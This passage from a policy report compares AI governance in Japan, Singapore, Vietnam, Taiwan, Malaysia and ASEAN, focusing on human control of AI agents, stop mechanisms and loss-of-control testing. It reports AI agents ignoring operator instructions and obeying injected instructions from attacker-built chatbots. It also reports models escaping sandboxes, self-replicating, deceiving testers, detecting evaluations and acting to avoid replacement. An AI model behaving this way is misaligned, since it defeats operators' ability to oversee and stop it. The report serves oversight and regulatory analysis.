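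The main objection is that the Act gives nobody in government the power to compel a test or a halt. How much this matters depends on what the developer wants. If a company is already trying to stop its own system, an order to stop adds nothing. The company needs technical help and quick action from other companies, such as the hosts of any rented servers. Most of those hosts will also have a duty to cooperate under Article 7, because they use AI in their business, and many would help even without that duty.

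Advice is weakest when the developer could stop the system but doesn't want to. The developer may think the problem is minor, fear losing customers or falling behind a competitor, or wrongly believe that it still has control. The government has no right to test the model, so it could not easily show that the company was wrong. Guidance under Article 16 is also supposed to rest on the results of a study. Officials could telephone the company within an hour, but they would have little to support their advice until they had examined evidence that the company holds.

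A narrow emergency power would meet this objection while keeping most of the advantages of soft law. The government could keep its guidelines for ordinary matters and gain the right to demand logs and order a temporary halt when a system was acting against its operator's instructions and the problem was spreading. Some companies would become more guarded with officials, and foreign developers might release fewer products in Japan. These drawbacks seem acceptable because officials would rarely use the power.

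The government has left room for such a change. In its July 2026 plan, it undertakes to review its rules, including the Act, "proactively and continuously" because of risks from frontier AI. It also plans to carry out Article 16 studies in a more agile way and to have the Strategic Headquarters gather information on incidents, so that ministries can see where their own rules need work. In August, One Asia Lawyers concluded that the present law is an interim step. But the plan sets no date for a bill, and it does not propose compulsory testing, incident reporting or a power to halt a system. The government intends to revise the plan every year, so the next version is due around the summer of 2027.

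## What does Singapore ask of organisations that use AI agents?

Singapore has no general AI statute. It publishes voluntary guidance for organisations that use AI, and relies on its financial regulator and older laws on data, cybersecurity and products for enforcement. Its guidance on agents is more practical than Japan's and deals directly with the kind of failure that emptied Summer Yue's inbox.

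The main document is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital and media industries. The digital development minister, Josephine Teo, announced the first version in Davos on 22 January, according to her ministry's statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

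The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do. An agent that plans freely but can only read files has high autonomy and a small action-space. China's May guidelines put an office agent that drafts letters in the same starting group as one that spends money, but Singapore's distinction would separate them.

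### Limiting an agent before it starts

In the first of the framework's four parts, IMDA asks organisations to assess the risk of each use and limit it in advance. The possible damage depends on how much error is tolerable in the field, what data and systems the agent can reach, whether it can change them or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Damage is more likely when the agent has more autonomy, the task is more complex, or the agent is more exposed to untrusted material such as web pages. IMDA sets no scores or cut-offs, so two companies could assess the same agent quite differently.

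For example, Dayos, a Singapore software company, carried out such an assessment by scoring every type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

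Once an organisation has chosen a use, it should give the agent only the tools and data the task needs, and have it follow a fixed procedure where one exists. It should design ways to take the agent offline and contain the damage if it malfunctions. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and a central system should keep track of them all. Tracking matters for shutdown because an organisation can't switch off an agent it has forgotten it is running. An agent's permissions should generally expire, and should not exceed those of the person who authorised it.

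The most useful advice in this part is to prefer limits that work whatever the agent decides. If an agent should not use a tool, the organisation should block its access instead of instructing it not to use the tool. IMDA's case study on OpenClaw, the software Yue was using, says that limits written as instructions "may be bypassed or 'forgotten'", as Yue's instruction was. The case study also advises against installing OpenClaw on a main work or personal device that holds sensitive data.

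Not every company in the document follows the advice closely. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal agents around the clock and gives the system as much information as possible so that it can coordinate teams. IMDA included the company because it placed stricter controls on its first public-facing agent, but the internal system does not fit well with the principle of minimum access. The framework can allow this because it is voluntary, while a binding rule would have to forbid it or make an exception.

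### Approval, and reviewers who stop reading

The second part is about human accountability. Senior managers decide what the organisation may use agents for, product teams build, test and monitor them, security staff set the basic safeguards, and users report problems. When an outside supplier provides the agent, the contract should settle who is responsible for what. If the supplier reveals too little about how the agent works, the organisation should use the agent for fewer tasks or find another one.

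People should approve an agent's actions at defined checkpoints. IMDA suggests four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work;
- actions for which the user has asked to give approval.

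Singapore gives examples of irreversible actions and recommends that a person normally approve such actions before an AI agent takes them. China's guidelines leave open whether a person should approve them first. Singapore's list is only a suggestion, so an organisation can still decide otherwise.

IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent. It also treats automation bias as a growing problem, because people tend to stop checking agents that have worked well for months. Approval requests should therefore be short and state the risk, and reviewers should know enough about the subject to judge them. Organisations should also track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals, and how quickly they respond. A very low rejection rate or very fast responses may mean that reviewers are approving requests without reading them.

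These measures are easy to collect, because most approval systems already record the decision and the time. But a low rejection rate could mean either that reviewers aren't checking carefully or that the agent is good at its job. A company could find out which by occasionally inserting a request that a careful reviewer should reject, though the framework doesn't suggest this.

Singapore also recommends that the system refuse an action by default if no supervisor can be reached or no approval policy covers the action. It further recommends teaching reviewers that the reasoning an agent displays may not reflect why it acted, so a convincing explanation is not enough to justify approval.

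#### Tencent's CodeBuddy

CodeBuddy, a coding agent that the Chinese company Tencent built and its engineers use, can write, test and deploy software. It can read files without approval but must ask before changing them, and that approval lasts for one session. It must also ask before running a system command, but an engineer's approval holds permanently for that project or command. Users and organisations can loosen these settings for a prototype or tighten them for a project with access to live systems.

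Permanent approval reduces the number of prompts, but an engineer's decision in March still applies in November. Tencent addresses this by monitoring commands as they come. For example, an engineer may have approved a command that fetches documentation from a website. If a later command starts the same way but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. Before backing up a database, for example, it tells the engineer where the copy will go and that the original will not change. This helps people who can't read the command, but they then rely on the agent's own description of what it is about to do. The case study describes Tencent's settings but doesn't report how often engineers refuse a request or how many harmful commands the monitoring has caught.

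### Controls from design to daily use

The third part covers technical work. Before release, an organisation should test whether the agent completes its task, follows policy, asks for approval when it should and calls the right tools with the right permissions. The organisation should run the tests many times, because agents can respond differently to the same input. It should also test agents both separately and together. In the OpenClaw case study, IMDA adds that testers should attempt forbidden actions to check that the restrictions hold.

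Google and three Singapore agencies ran tests like these on agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. One use of the agents was to check the safety of other companies' chatbots, so the testers considered what would happen if an attacker built a chatbot whose answers contained harmful instructions. Sometimes the agent obeyed and went to whatever web address it was given. An organisation therefore has to worry about instructions from the systems its agent interacts with, as well as those from the user.

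#### GovTech's phased release

IMDA recommends releasing agents gradually. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds Singapore's digital public services, did so with coding agents, introducing Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and Claude Code in April 2026.

In the first phase, only GovTech's own employees could use the agents, and only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and held less data. GovTech also barred connections through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside tools and data. It built central logging and tested a process for connecting agents to approved servers from a closed environment. The second phase was just beginning when the case study appeared. It extends the agents to developers in other agencies, and then to vendors and contractors. The first approved connection is to the design tool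 Figma.

GovTech changed its approach to approvals because reviewers were getting too many requests. It let users run agents in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where the agent can carry out some commands without approval. This replaces some human review with a technical limit, which is consistent with the framework's preference for limits that don't depend on people paying attention. It also makes the quality of the sandbox much more important.

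#### Monitoring and stopping

After release, organisations should log what agents do and set thresholds for alerts. IMDA's examples of events that could trigger an alert are an attempt at unauthorised access and too many uses of the same tool within a set time. Low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review. More serious ones might require pausing the agent until a person has looked at the case. For a "catastrophic agentic malfunction or compromise", organisations should consider terminating the agent and switching to a fallback.

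Singapore's framework is more useful to an engineer than China's safety framework on circuit breakers, because it gives examples of what should trigger one. But organisations choose their own thresholds, and the framework doesn't set how quickly an agent must stop or require anyone to tell the authorities. It recommends that nobody be able to delete the logs of failures, which should apply to agents as well as staff.

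An organisation should also decide in advance which changes to an agent require a new review. A reworded prompt may need only a light check, while a new underlying model or more autonomy may need a full review.

### What users should know

The fourth part is about the people who use agents. Organisations should tell customers at the start of a conversation that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, how it uses personal data and which person to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who use agents in their work also need training in how agents commonly fail, such as by getting stuck in a loop after an error.

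IMDA also warns that if agents take over the simple tasks on which new staff used to learn, employees may no longer know how to do the work when an agent is unavailable. A company that can't do the work by hand will also hesitate to switch the agent off.

### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. The figures here are invented, since IMDA leaves such choices to each organisation.

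The agent can read orders and delivery records, and can send a refund to the card that paid for the order. It can't pay anyone else, alter an order or change its own limits. It may refund up to S$100 by itself, and a supervisor approves anything larger. The framework suggests requiring approval for irreversible actions, including payments, but it also describes agents that need approval only above a set amount, so it is reasonable to let the agent make small refunds without approval. The payment system enforces all these limits, so they still apply if a customer's message causes the agent to ignore shop policy.

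A limit on each payment is not enough. An agent that issued a S$100 refund every second would pay out S$360,000 in an hour without needing approval. With a daily cap of S$5,000, the payment system would block further refunds after the first 50, in less than a minute. The shop also needs a limit for each order, or the agent could split a S$300 refund into three refunds of S$100.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, uses similar limits for an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, then blocks and logs any that it doesn't allow.

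The framework has no standard form to fill in, but its advice implies records like those in the table.

| Subject | The shop's choice | What it would document |
|---|---|---|
| Use and risk | Refunds only | The risk assessment, and who accepted the remaining risk |
| Identity and permissions | A separate account for the agent, with access to orders and refunds | The permissions, who granted them and when they expire |
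| Approval | A supervisor decides above S$100 | Each request, the decision and the time it took |
| Testing | Duplicate claims, false claims and attempts to exceed the limits | The results, with new tests after each change of model |
| Monitoring | An alert after three blocked refunds in an hour, or when the daily cap is reached | Every action and blocked attempt, in a log that the agent can't edit |
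| Stopping | The payment system pauses the agent after an alert | Who can end the agent's access, and how staff take over |
| Customers | A notice that an agent is answering, with a human contact | The notice, and complaints about the agent |

If the agent repeatedly tried to refund the same order, the payment system would pause it at the third blocked attempt and alert the supervisor. If the supervisor found a fault, they would cancel the agent's credentials so it could not issue refunds even if the program kept running. Staff would then process requests by hand and use the log to find refunds already issued.

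Adding a second agent can create conflicts even when both agents work as designed. IMDA gives the example of a customer service agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while another agent blocks refunds above a certain amount to protect revenue. The shop would then promise a customer a refund and not pay it. It should refer such conflicts to a person and test the two agents together before customers use them.

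### What can bind an organisation

The shop would not break any law by ignoring the framework. A bank has more to consider, because the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Hogan Lovells lists banks, insurers, capital markets intermediaries and payment companies among the institutions covered by the earlier draft.

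No part of the guidelines had taken effect by early December 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the expectations on oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and capability start a year later. They apply when an institution uses AI, even if nothing has gone wrong. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) notes that institutions will also be accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them. This avoids a gap in South Korea's guidelines, under which an organisation that runs AI bought from another company may count only as a user.

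MAS guidelines are supervisory expectations. Breaching them is not an offence, but MAS can consider a bank's compliance when it assesses how risky the bank is. MAS notices are binding, and those on technology risk require a bank to tell MAS within an hour of discovering a malfunction that severely disrupts its operations or materially affects its service to customers. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it would apply if an agent froze thousands of accounts. The deadline in South Korea's draft notice is 24 hours.

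Tan reports that MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance agents need. In July 2026, MAS and a group of companies published a white paper on safeguards for financial agents that partly answers this question. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that the safeguards have to work in real time because agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene. The proposal covers how a system authorises an agent's action, when it brings in a person and what it records at each decision. Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* reports that companies have applied the proposal to payments, among other uses. It would suit the refund agent well, but it is not a rule.

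The Cyber Security Agency's guidance on agents is also voluntary. *Securing Agentic AI* (CSA, 2026), released in final form on 17 June, is an addendum to the agency's general guidelines on AI security. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes it as a set of practical measures that system owners can choose from. IMDA recommends the draft version for its method of tracing how untrusted data, such as a customer's message, could travel through a system and reach a tool that acts on it.

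The binding duties for most organisations come from general laws.

| Law | What triggers it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Act | An organisation handles personal data; a breach is reportable if it is likely to cause significant harm or affects at least 500 people | A report within three days of finding the breach reportable; orders; fines of up to S$1 million, or 10% of Singapore turnover for larger companies |
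| Cybersecurity Act | Someone acts without lawful authority in a way that harms a computer's security; reporting duties fall mainly on owners of critical systems | Investigation and, in serious cases, orders to take remedial steps or cease an activity |
| Sale of goods and negligence law | A product is not of satisfactory quality, or carelessness causes harm | Damages or other remedies in court |
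| Health Products Act | A company supplies a medical device, which can include AI software | Registration, reports of defects and recalls |

The data protection law is probably the most important of these for agents. It requires reasonable security against unauthorised access, disclosure, change or disposal, so it could cover an agent that deleted customer records as well as one that leaked them. A company that had given the agent unlimited access would struggle to show that its security was reasonable. The maximum fine is also far higher than the 30 million won in South Korea's AI Basic Act. But the law doesn't cover an agent that touches no personal data, even if nobody can stop it.

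The Cybersecurity Act comes closest to giving officials the power to halt an AI system. If an agent broke into a power company's network, officers could order the owner of an affected computer to disconnect it. The law is less clear about an agent that ignores its operator but uses only the permissions it was given. The company that granted those permissions might argue that the agent acted with lawful authority, so there was no cybersecurity incident.

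Singapore has no general statute that makes producers strictly liable for defective products, so a person harmed by an AI agent would usually have to prove breach of contract or negligence. They could cite the framework as evidence of what precautions were reasonable.

### Does the framework cover a model that resists its limits?

Most of the failures the framework describes come from an agent that misunderstands its task, an attacker who manipulates it, several agents that interact badly or an organisation that gives an agent too much access. The framework includes unauthorised actions among the risks, but it does not use the phrase "loss of control" and, unlike China's Framework 3.0, does not discuss a model that recognises a limit and works to get around it.

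Some of Singapore's measures would work even if an agent were trying to evade the rules. The payment system refuses a S$300 refund whether the agent has misread the policy or is trying to get around it. Expiring credentials and refusal by default also work in both cases. A strength of limits outside the model is that the organisation doesn't have to know why the agent misbehaves.

Other measures, including tests before release, depend on the model cooperating. One of IMDA's sample controls is to prompt the agent to reflect on whether its plan follows the user's instructions. This helps against mistakes but not against a model that intends to disobey. The framework also suggests using agents to monitor other agents, although it warns elsewhere that agents can coordinate without being told to, as when pricing agents settle on higher prices.

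The framework's biggest omission is that, unlike the Singapore Consensus, it never explicitly recommends putting the stop mechanism beyond the agent's reach.

The framework gives the model's developer almost no role. Developers appear at the start of its supply chain diagram, and after that mainly as outside parties with whom the deploying organisation should agree terms. A bank may be able to demand information from a leading AI company, but an online shop can't. The framework names no dangerous abilities that developers should test for and no test results that should delay a release, and it gives them no reason to report an escape.

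A developer that runs agents inside its own laboratory in Singapore also deploys them, so the framework seems to cover this internal use. China's Interim Measures exclude such use, and South Korea's Act leaves its coverage uncertain. The framework's most relevant advice for such a laboratory is that test environments should closely resemble real conditions, but that organisations should weigh this realism against the danger of giving agents early access to tools that affect the outside world.

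## Do other laws in the region address human control of AI?

Vietnam's AI law is binding and lets officials suspend or recall an AI system after a serious incident without first showing that anyone broke a rule. No other instrument covered here goes as far. Taiwan's statute mainly sets principles for government agencies, Malaysia's planned law is still a proposal, and the guides from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) are voluntary.

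### Vietnam's general rules

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law requires human oversight of AI systems on an official list, and action and reporting after a serious incident.

*Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026), the government news portal's English text, covers AI research, development, supply and use by Vietnamese and foreign organisations active in the country, except for work solely on defence, security or cryptography. Article 4 requires that people keep oversight of "all decisions and actions" of AI systems and be able to intervene in them. Because this applies to spelling checkers as well as train controllers, it can only work as a general aim.

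Article 7 is more concrete. It prohibits "obstructing, disabling, or falsifying" the mechanisms of human oversight, intervention and control that the law provides for. A manager who removed a required safeguard to save time could break this rule. Because the law binds only people and organisations, the rule would not apply to a model that switched off its own monitoring, though the model's developer would have to explain what happened.

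Vietnam's law also seems to cover models before their release. The October 2025 draft, reproduced in VIBonline's *Du thao Luat Tri tue nhan tao* (2025), excluded development and testing that stayed entirely inside an organisation and affected nobody outside it, as China's Interim Measures do. Article 1 of the final law has no such exclusion, and the law defines developers to include anyone who trains or tests a model and directly controls the technical work. In practice, the difference between the two countries' rules is smaller than it looks, because most of Vietnam's detailed duties begin only when someone puts a system into use.

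### A list that counts human approval

The law has three risk levels. High-risk systems can cause significant harm to people, organisations or the state. Medium-risk systems can mislead or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or its output. All others are low-risk. Providers classify their own systems before use, and must notify the science ministry if the risk is medium or high.

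Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026, narrows the top risk level considerably. Nam Dương explains in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, a legal advice column in the newspaper Lao Dong, that a system is high-risk only if it is on the Prime Minister's list. Models have no risk level unless they are part of a particular system. A frontier model still in the laboratory therefore can't be high-risk, however capable it is.

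The Vietnamese Prime Minister's office issued a list of high-risk AI systems on 30 June 2026, and it took effect on 15 August. LuatVietnam's English translation, *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), has 46 entries in six sectors, with 31 in transport. Many entries apply only if the system acts without a person's approval.

| System | What makes it high-risk | Who assesses it before use |
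|---|---|---|
| Bank transactions | It creates and approves high-value transactions that nobody reviews first | The provider, or an assessor it hires |
| Traffic signals and train dispatch | It changes signals or routes without a competent person's approval, and can directly affect safety | The provider, or an assessor it hires |
| Air traffic control | It separates aircraft or clears them to land without a controller's approval | The provider, or an assessor it hires |
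| Robots that treat patients | No health professional has to confirm each change of settings | An outside certification body |
| Welfare payments under ethnic policies | It stops payments on suspicion of fraud before anyone checks independently | An outside certification body |

A system's autonomy therefore helps determine whether Vietnam's rules apply to it. South Korea's guidelines on high-impact AI also consider how much a person intervenes, but Vietnam sets the condition for each system in a binding decision. An inspector can check such a condition fairly easily, for example whether an air traffic controller has to approve a landing.

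As in South Korea, a bank can take its system off the list by having an employee approve each transaction, even if the review becomes a formality. Some entries guard against this by requiring "independent" approval or verification. The list doesn't specify how much time or information the reviewer needs.

Vietnam's list of sectors also leaves gaps. It has no separate sector for energy or hiring, both of which are on South Korea's list. An AI system that ran a city's water supply would be covered if its outputs took effect immediately, because one of the transport entries includes critical technical infrastructure. It is less clear whether that entry covers the national power grid. An office agent with access to a company's payments and servers would normally not be classed as high-risk.

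Only six entries require an outside certificate: four on ethnic and religious affairs, one on surgical robots and one on biometric identification in court cases. Under the AI law, a provider can assess its own air traffic control system, though aviation rules may require more. Outside assessment would do more to prevent loss of control over AI in air traffic control than in welfare offices, which suggests that the certification rules have a different aim.

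### Oversight by both the maker and the operator

Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them and intervene. The duty extends to deployers, the law's term for organisations that use AI in their work. Nam Dương explains in *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?* that the decree requires deployers to monitor the system for deviations and keep their own means of intervening. If they find a risk of serious damage, they must promptly do what they can to reduce it, and tell the provider and the authorities.

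A railway operator that uses AI has its own duties in Vietnam, but under South Korea's guidelines it may count only as a user whom others must protect.

These duties apply to systems that the list defines by the absence of human approval, so oversight here probably means watching a system and being able to stop it, rather than approving each action in advance. A provider must show that its system meets the requirements before anyone may use it, so a listed system with no means of intervention can't lawfully enter service. But neither the law nor the decree's rules on high-risk systems limit how long a stop may take, or require that the AI be unable to interfere with the stop.

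Most of these requirements are not yet due in Vietnam. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), operators generally have until 1 March 2027 to comply, including for systems that enter service in the first six months after the list took effect. Systems already running in health care, education and finance have until 1 September 2027. During the transition, officials can still suspend or shut down an existing system if they find it poses a risk of serious harm.

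### What happens after a serious incident

The incident rules apply at every risk level, so they can cover the office agent that the list leaves out. A serious incident is an event during a system's operation that causes or risks significant harm to life, health, human rights, property, cybersecurity, public order or the environment. Disruption of information systems critical to national security also counts.

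Once an incident occurs in Vietnam, developers and providers must promptly repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help fix it. The authorities can also require a suspension, a recall or a new assessment "when necessary". They can order a suspension even if no rule has been broken, whereas the main AI rules in South Korea and China allow officials to do so only after a breach.

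Suppose an agent copies itself to rented servers and ignores its operator but has not yet damaged anything. The statute's phrase "poses a risk" suggests that this is already a serious incident, because a program that spreads without control threatens cybersecurity. However, Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) lists the incidents covered by the decree as those involving death, serious effects on health, significant property damage, serious infringements of rights or disruption of essential services. A company might argue from that list that it has nothing to report yet. The broader reading seems better because the statute ranks above the decree, but a company could find support for either.

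According to Tilleke & Gibbins, companies must file a first report within 72 hours for urgent incidents and five working days for other serious ones, with a follow-up within 15 days. They must also preserve the relevant logs. MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) reports that earlier drafts were stricter. Three days is a long time if an agent is still spreading, although companies must act promptly even before they report. In early June, the online portal for these reports had not opened, and the government had announced no formal alternative.

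Officials investigating an incident are in a stronger position than those in Japan because companies under inspection must hand over system logs, technical files and training data. The law leaves the details of administrative penalties to the government.

Victims are also better placed than in China, where they usually have to prove fault. The deployer must pay compensation for damage caused by a high-risk system even if everyone followed the rules, and can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer. The exceptions are damage caused entirely by the victim's intentional fault, and force majeure or a state of emergency. Courts should be reluctant to accept an AI system's unexpected behaviour as force majeure, because the law requires deployers to prepare for such behaviour.

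### Taiwan's principles for government

Taiwan's legislature passed the AI Basic Act in December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026. Its principles apply when the government promotes AI research and use. The act does not specify when companies take on duties, which depend on later rules.

The Act defines AI as a system capable of operating autonomously that produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions affecting a physical or virtual environment. As in South Korea, autonomy is part of the general definition, so a more autonomous system faces no extra duty. Article 4 uses the word differently, listing "human autonomy", or people's right to decide for themselves, as one of seven principles. The government should support that right, respect basic rights and cultural values, and "allow human oversight".

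Allowing oversight is a modest goal, because it could mean only that a person may look at what a system does, without any power to change it. The principle on security and safety calls for robust, safe systems and protection against threats and attacks. A model that resisted its own operator would hardly be safe, but the measures named in the principle mainly concern attackers.

Chang Chung-hsin (2026), in *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*, an article on the Act and intellectual property, explains that the principles are national policy for government agencies to follow. To turn them into rules, the digital ministry is to draw up a framework for classifying risks, and the authority for each sector is then to write its own regulations and help industry prepare guidelines. Tseng and Cheng, in *The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act is promulgated and enters into force*, note that warnings and liability rules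 for high-risk AI also depend on later measures.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has completed version 1.0 of its risk classification framework, which the law firm Morrison Foerster lists among Taiwan's AI rules. According to the ministry's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, the framework's role is to help sector authorities identify, assess and respond to risks. A duty to build a stop mechanism would therefore have to come from the transport, health or financial regulator, or from another statute. No single regulator is clearly responsible for general-purpose agents, as is also the case under China's sector-based grading.

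### Malaysia's planned law

Malaysia has no AI statute yet. Its National AI Office held a consultation on an AI Governance Bill from 10 to 31 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National AI Office closes consultation on AI Governance Bill including testing requirements* (2026), the proposed bill would apply to developing, marketing or using an AI system in Malaysia, and responsibilities would depend on risk and each party's role.

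Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) describes the consultation paper as covering the entire AI life cycle. The paper defines an AI system as the operative system through which AI works, whether it stands alone or forms part of another product. A model not yet built into a working system might fall outside that definition. According to MLex's *Malaysia launches consultation on AI governance bill* (2026), the framework includes safeguards, incident reporting and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test systems under supervision.

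The paper sets out the bill's main components, so any wording on human control or shutdown is still undecided. The most relevant proposal is a general statutory duty of care. The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia’s AI bill to introduce statutory duty of care for developers* (2026) reports that deputy digital minister Wilson Ugak Kumbong told parliament the bill would impose this duty on those who develop and implement AI, to manage risks and prevent harm.

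A duty of care could cover loss of control without mentioning it. A company that released an agent with broad permissions and no reliable way to stop it would struggle to show that it had taken care. But a duty of care gives engineers little guidance in advance, and unless the bill also lets a regulator act early, a court may apply it only after someone has been hurt. Early warning will depend more on the incident reporting rules, particularly on whether they cover near misses.

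Malaysia's proposed AI law may still change substantially. CyberPeace's *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming* describes a proposal that leans towards enabling AI, with sandboxes, guidance and incident reporting alongside enforcement powers. It also reports that law firms asked for harsher penalties and clearer thresholds, and suggests that the bill could be tougher when it reaches parliament.

### The ASEAN guides

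ASEAN, whose members include Singapore, Vietnam and Malaysia, has published two voluntary guides for organisations that design, develop or deploy AI. The *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* appeared in February 2024, and an expanded guide on generative AI followed in January 2025. No authority can penalise an organisation for ignoring either guide.

The 2024 guide asks organisations to choose a level of human involvement according to how likely and how severe the possible harm is. It takes three levels from Singapore's earlier guidance:

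- *human-in-the-loop*: the AI makes recommendations, and a person keeps full control of the decision;
- *human-over-the-loop*: the AI acts while a person supervises and can take over when something unexpected happens;
- *human-out-of-the-loop*: the AI acts by itself, with no option for a person to override it.

A bank's lending system could recommend loans to a credit officer, grant them while the officer watches, or grant them with nobody able to intervene. Vietnam's list would cover the second and third arrangements if the loans were large enough, but not the first. The second would be lawful if the officer had a working way to intervene. The third would conflict with the law's requirements on human intervention, whereas the ASEAN guide lets the bank decide whether the risk is low enough for that arrangement.

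The ASEAN levels describe how an organisation sets up a system, but an agent may not stay at the level chosen for it. Summer Yue was in the loop until her agent lost the instruction to wait. After that she was in practice out of the loop, because she couldn't stop the agent from her phone. Organisations that use the levels should therefore also check what enforces them.

The 2025 guide covers generative AI and concentrates on problems such as false answers, deepfakes, bias and leaks of confidential information. Its recommendations, aimed largely at policymakers, include incident reporting, testing, and research on safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). These could help governments detect and prepare for a loss of control, but they don't give operators a procedure for stopping an agent. A company in another ASEAN country that needs one would do better to borrow the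 framework from Singapore's IMDA, which covers permissions, alerts and termination.

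## What tests for loss of control exist in the region, and does any result have legal effect?

Researchers, public institutes and companies in East and Southeast Asia test AI models for signs of loss of control, or advise others on how to test them. Nearly all of this work is voluntary. South Korea's AI Basic Act gives test results some legal effect, because developers of models above its compute threshold must reduce the risks they find and report to the science minister. None of the rules covered here requires a developer to hold back a general-purpose model because it did badly on a loss-of-control test.

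### What the tests try to measure

In a typical test, researchers give a model a task in a closed environment and record whether it does anything that would make it harder to correct or stop. They mostly look for four kinds of behaviour:

- *self-replication*: whether the model can obtain computing power, copy itself to another machine and keep running there;
- *leaving the test environment*: whether it reaches files or networks outside the area set aside for it, as the Chinese model Kimi K3 did in 2026;
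- *deception*: whether what it tells its operators matches what it did, and whether it hides its abilities;
- *resisting shutdown*: whether it stops when someone orders it to in the middle of a task.

Testers also distinguish capability from propensity, which is how often a model uses an ability and why. A model that copies itself when asked has the capability, but this doesn't show it would ever do so unasked.

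RepliBench, a test from Britain's AI Security Institute, breaks self-replication into stages. In results from the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were strongest at the early stages, such as obtaining computing power and money. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to those machines. The institute warns that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to without being told.

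Scores on separate stages can be misleading, because a model has to complete all of them. A model with an 80% chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four only about 41% of the time. But a real agent could try again after a failure. The 2025 results are also more than a year old, and newer models are much better at long tasks.

### Why passing a test is weak evidence

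A model might behave worse than it does in tests if it is given different instructions, better tools or more time. For this reason, the Singapore AI Safety Institute considers current tests insufficient to rule out any particular harmful ability or behaviour. It cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. Results also depend on the set-up, since a model with memory and tools can do things the same model can't do in a chat window.

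Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better because of it. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the output often mentioned that the model might be in an evaluation. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of how well the model's real behaviour matched what people intended.

The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That leaves testers very few cases in which to see how the model acts without that suspicion, though the figure doesn't show that the model was sure or that it changed its behaviour each time.

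Suppose testers run 1,000 trials, and the model raises the possibility of a test in 960 of them. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of trials when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. Only the other 40 trials could then reveal misbehaviour, and the chance that none of them would is 0.99^40, or about 67%. If the model had suspected nothing in all 1,000 trials, the testers would almost certainly have found some misbehaviour.

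Testers can partly make up for this by reading a model's written reasoning about its next step, but that method is also becoming less reliable. The AI Security Institute reports that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In a separate study of its testing methods, the institute noted that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. A test that offers no realistic chance of success would miss such a model.

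A failed test is more informative than a passed one because it proves that the behaviour it tests for can occur under some conditions. Regulators could reasonably act on a failure without treating a pass as clearance.

### What the Singapore Consensus recommends

The 2026 Singapore Consensus section on assessing loss-of-control risk lists abilities that could help an AI system undermine human control, including evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money or computing power, carrying out cyberattacks and doing AI research. The Singapore AI Safety Institute reports growing evidence that models have all of these abilities, and some evidence that they use them in certain scenarios, for instance to avoid being replaced. But it judges that current abilities are still not enough for a full loss of control.

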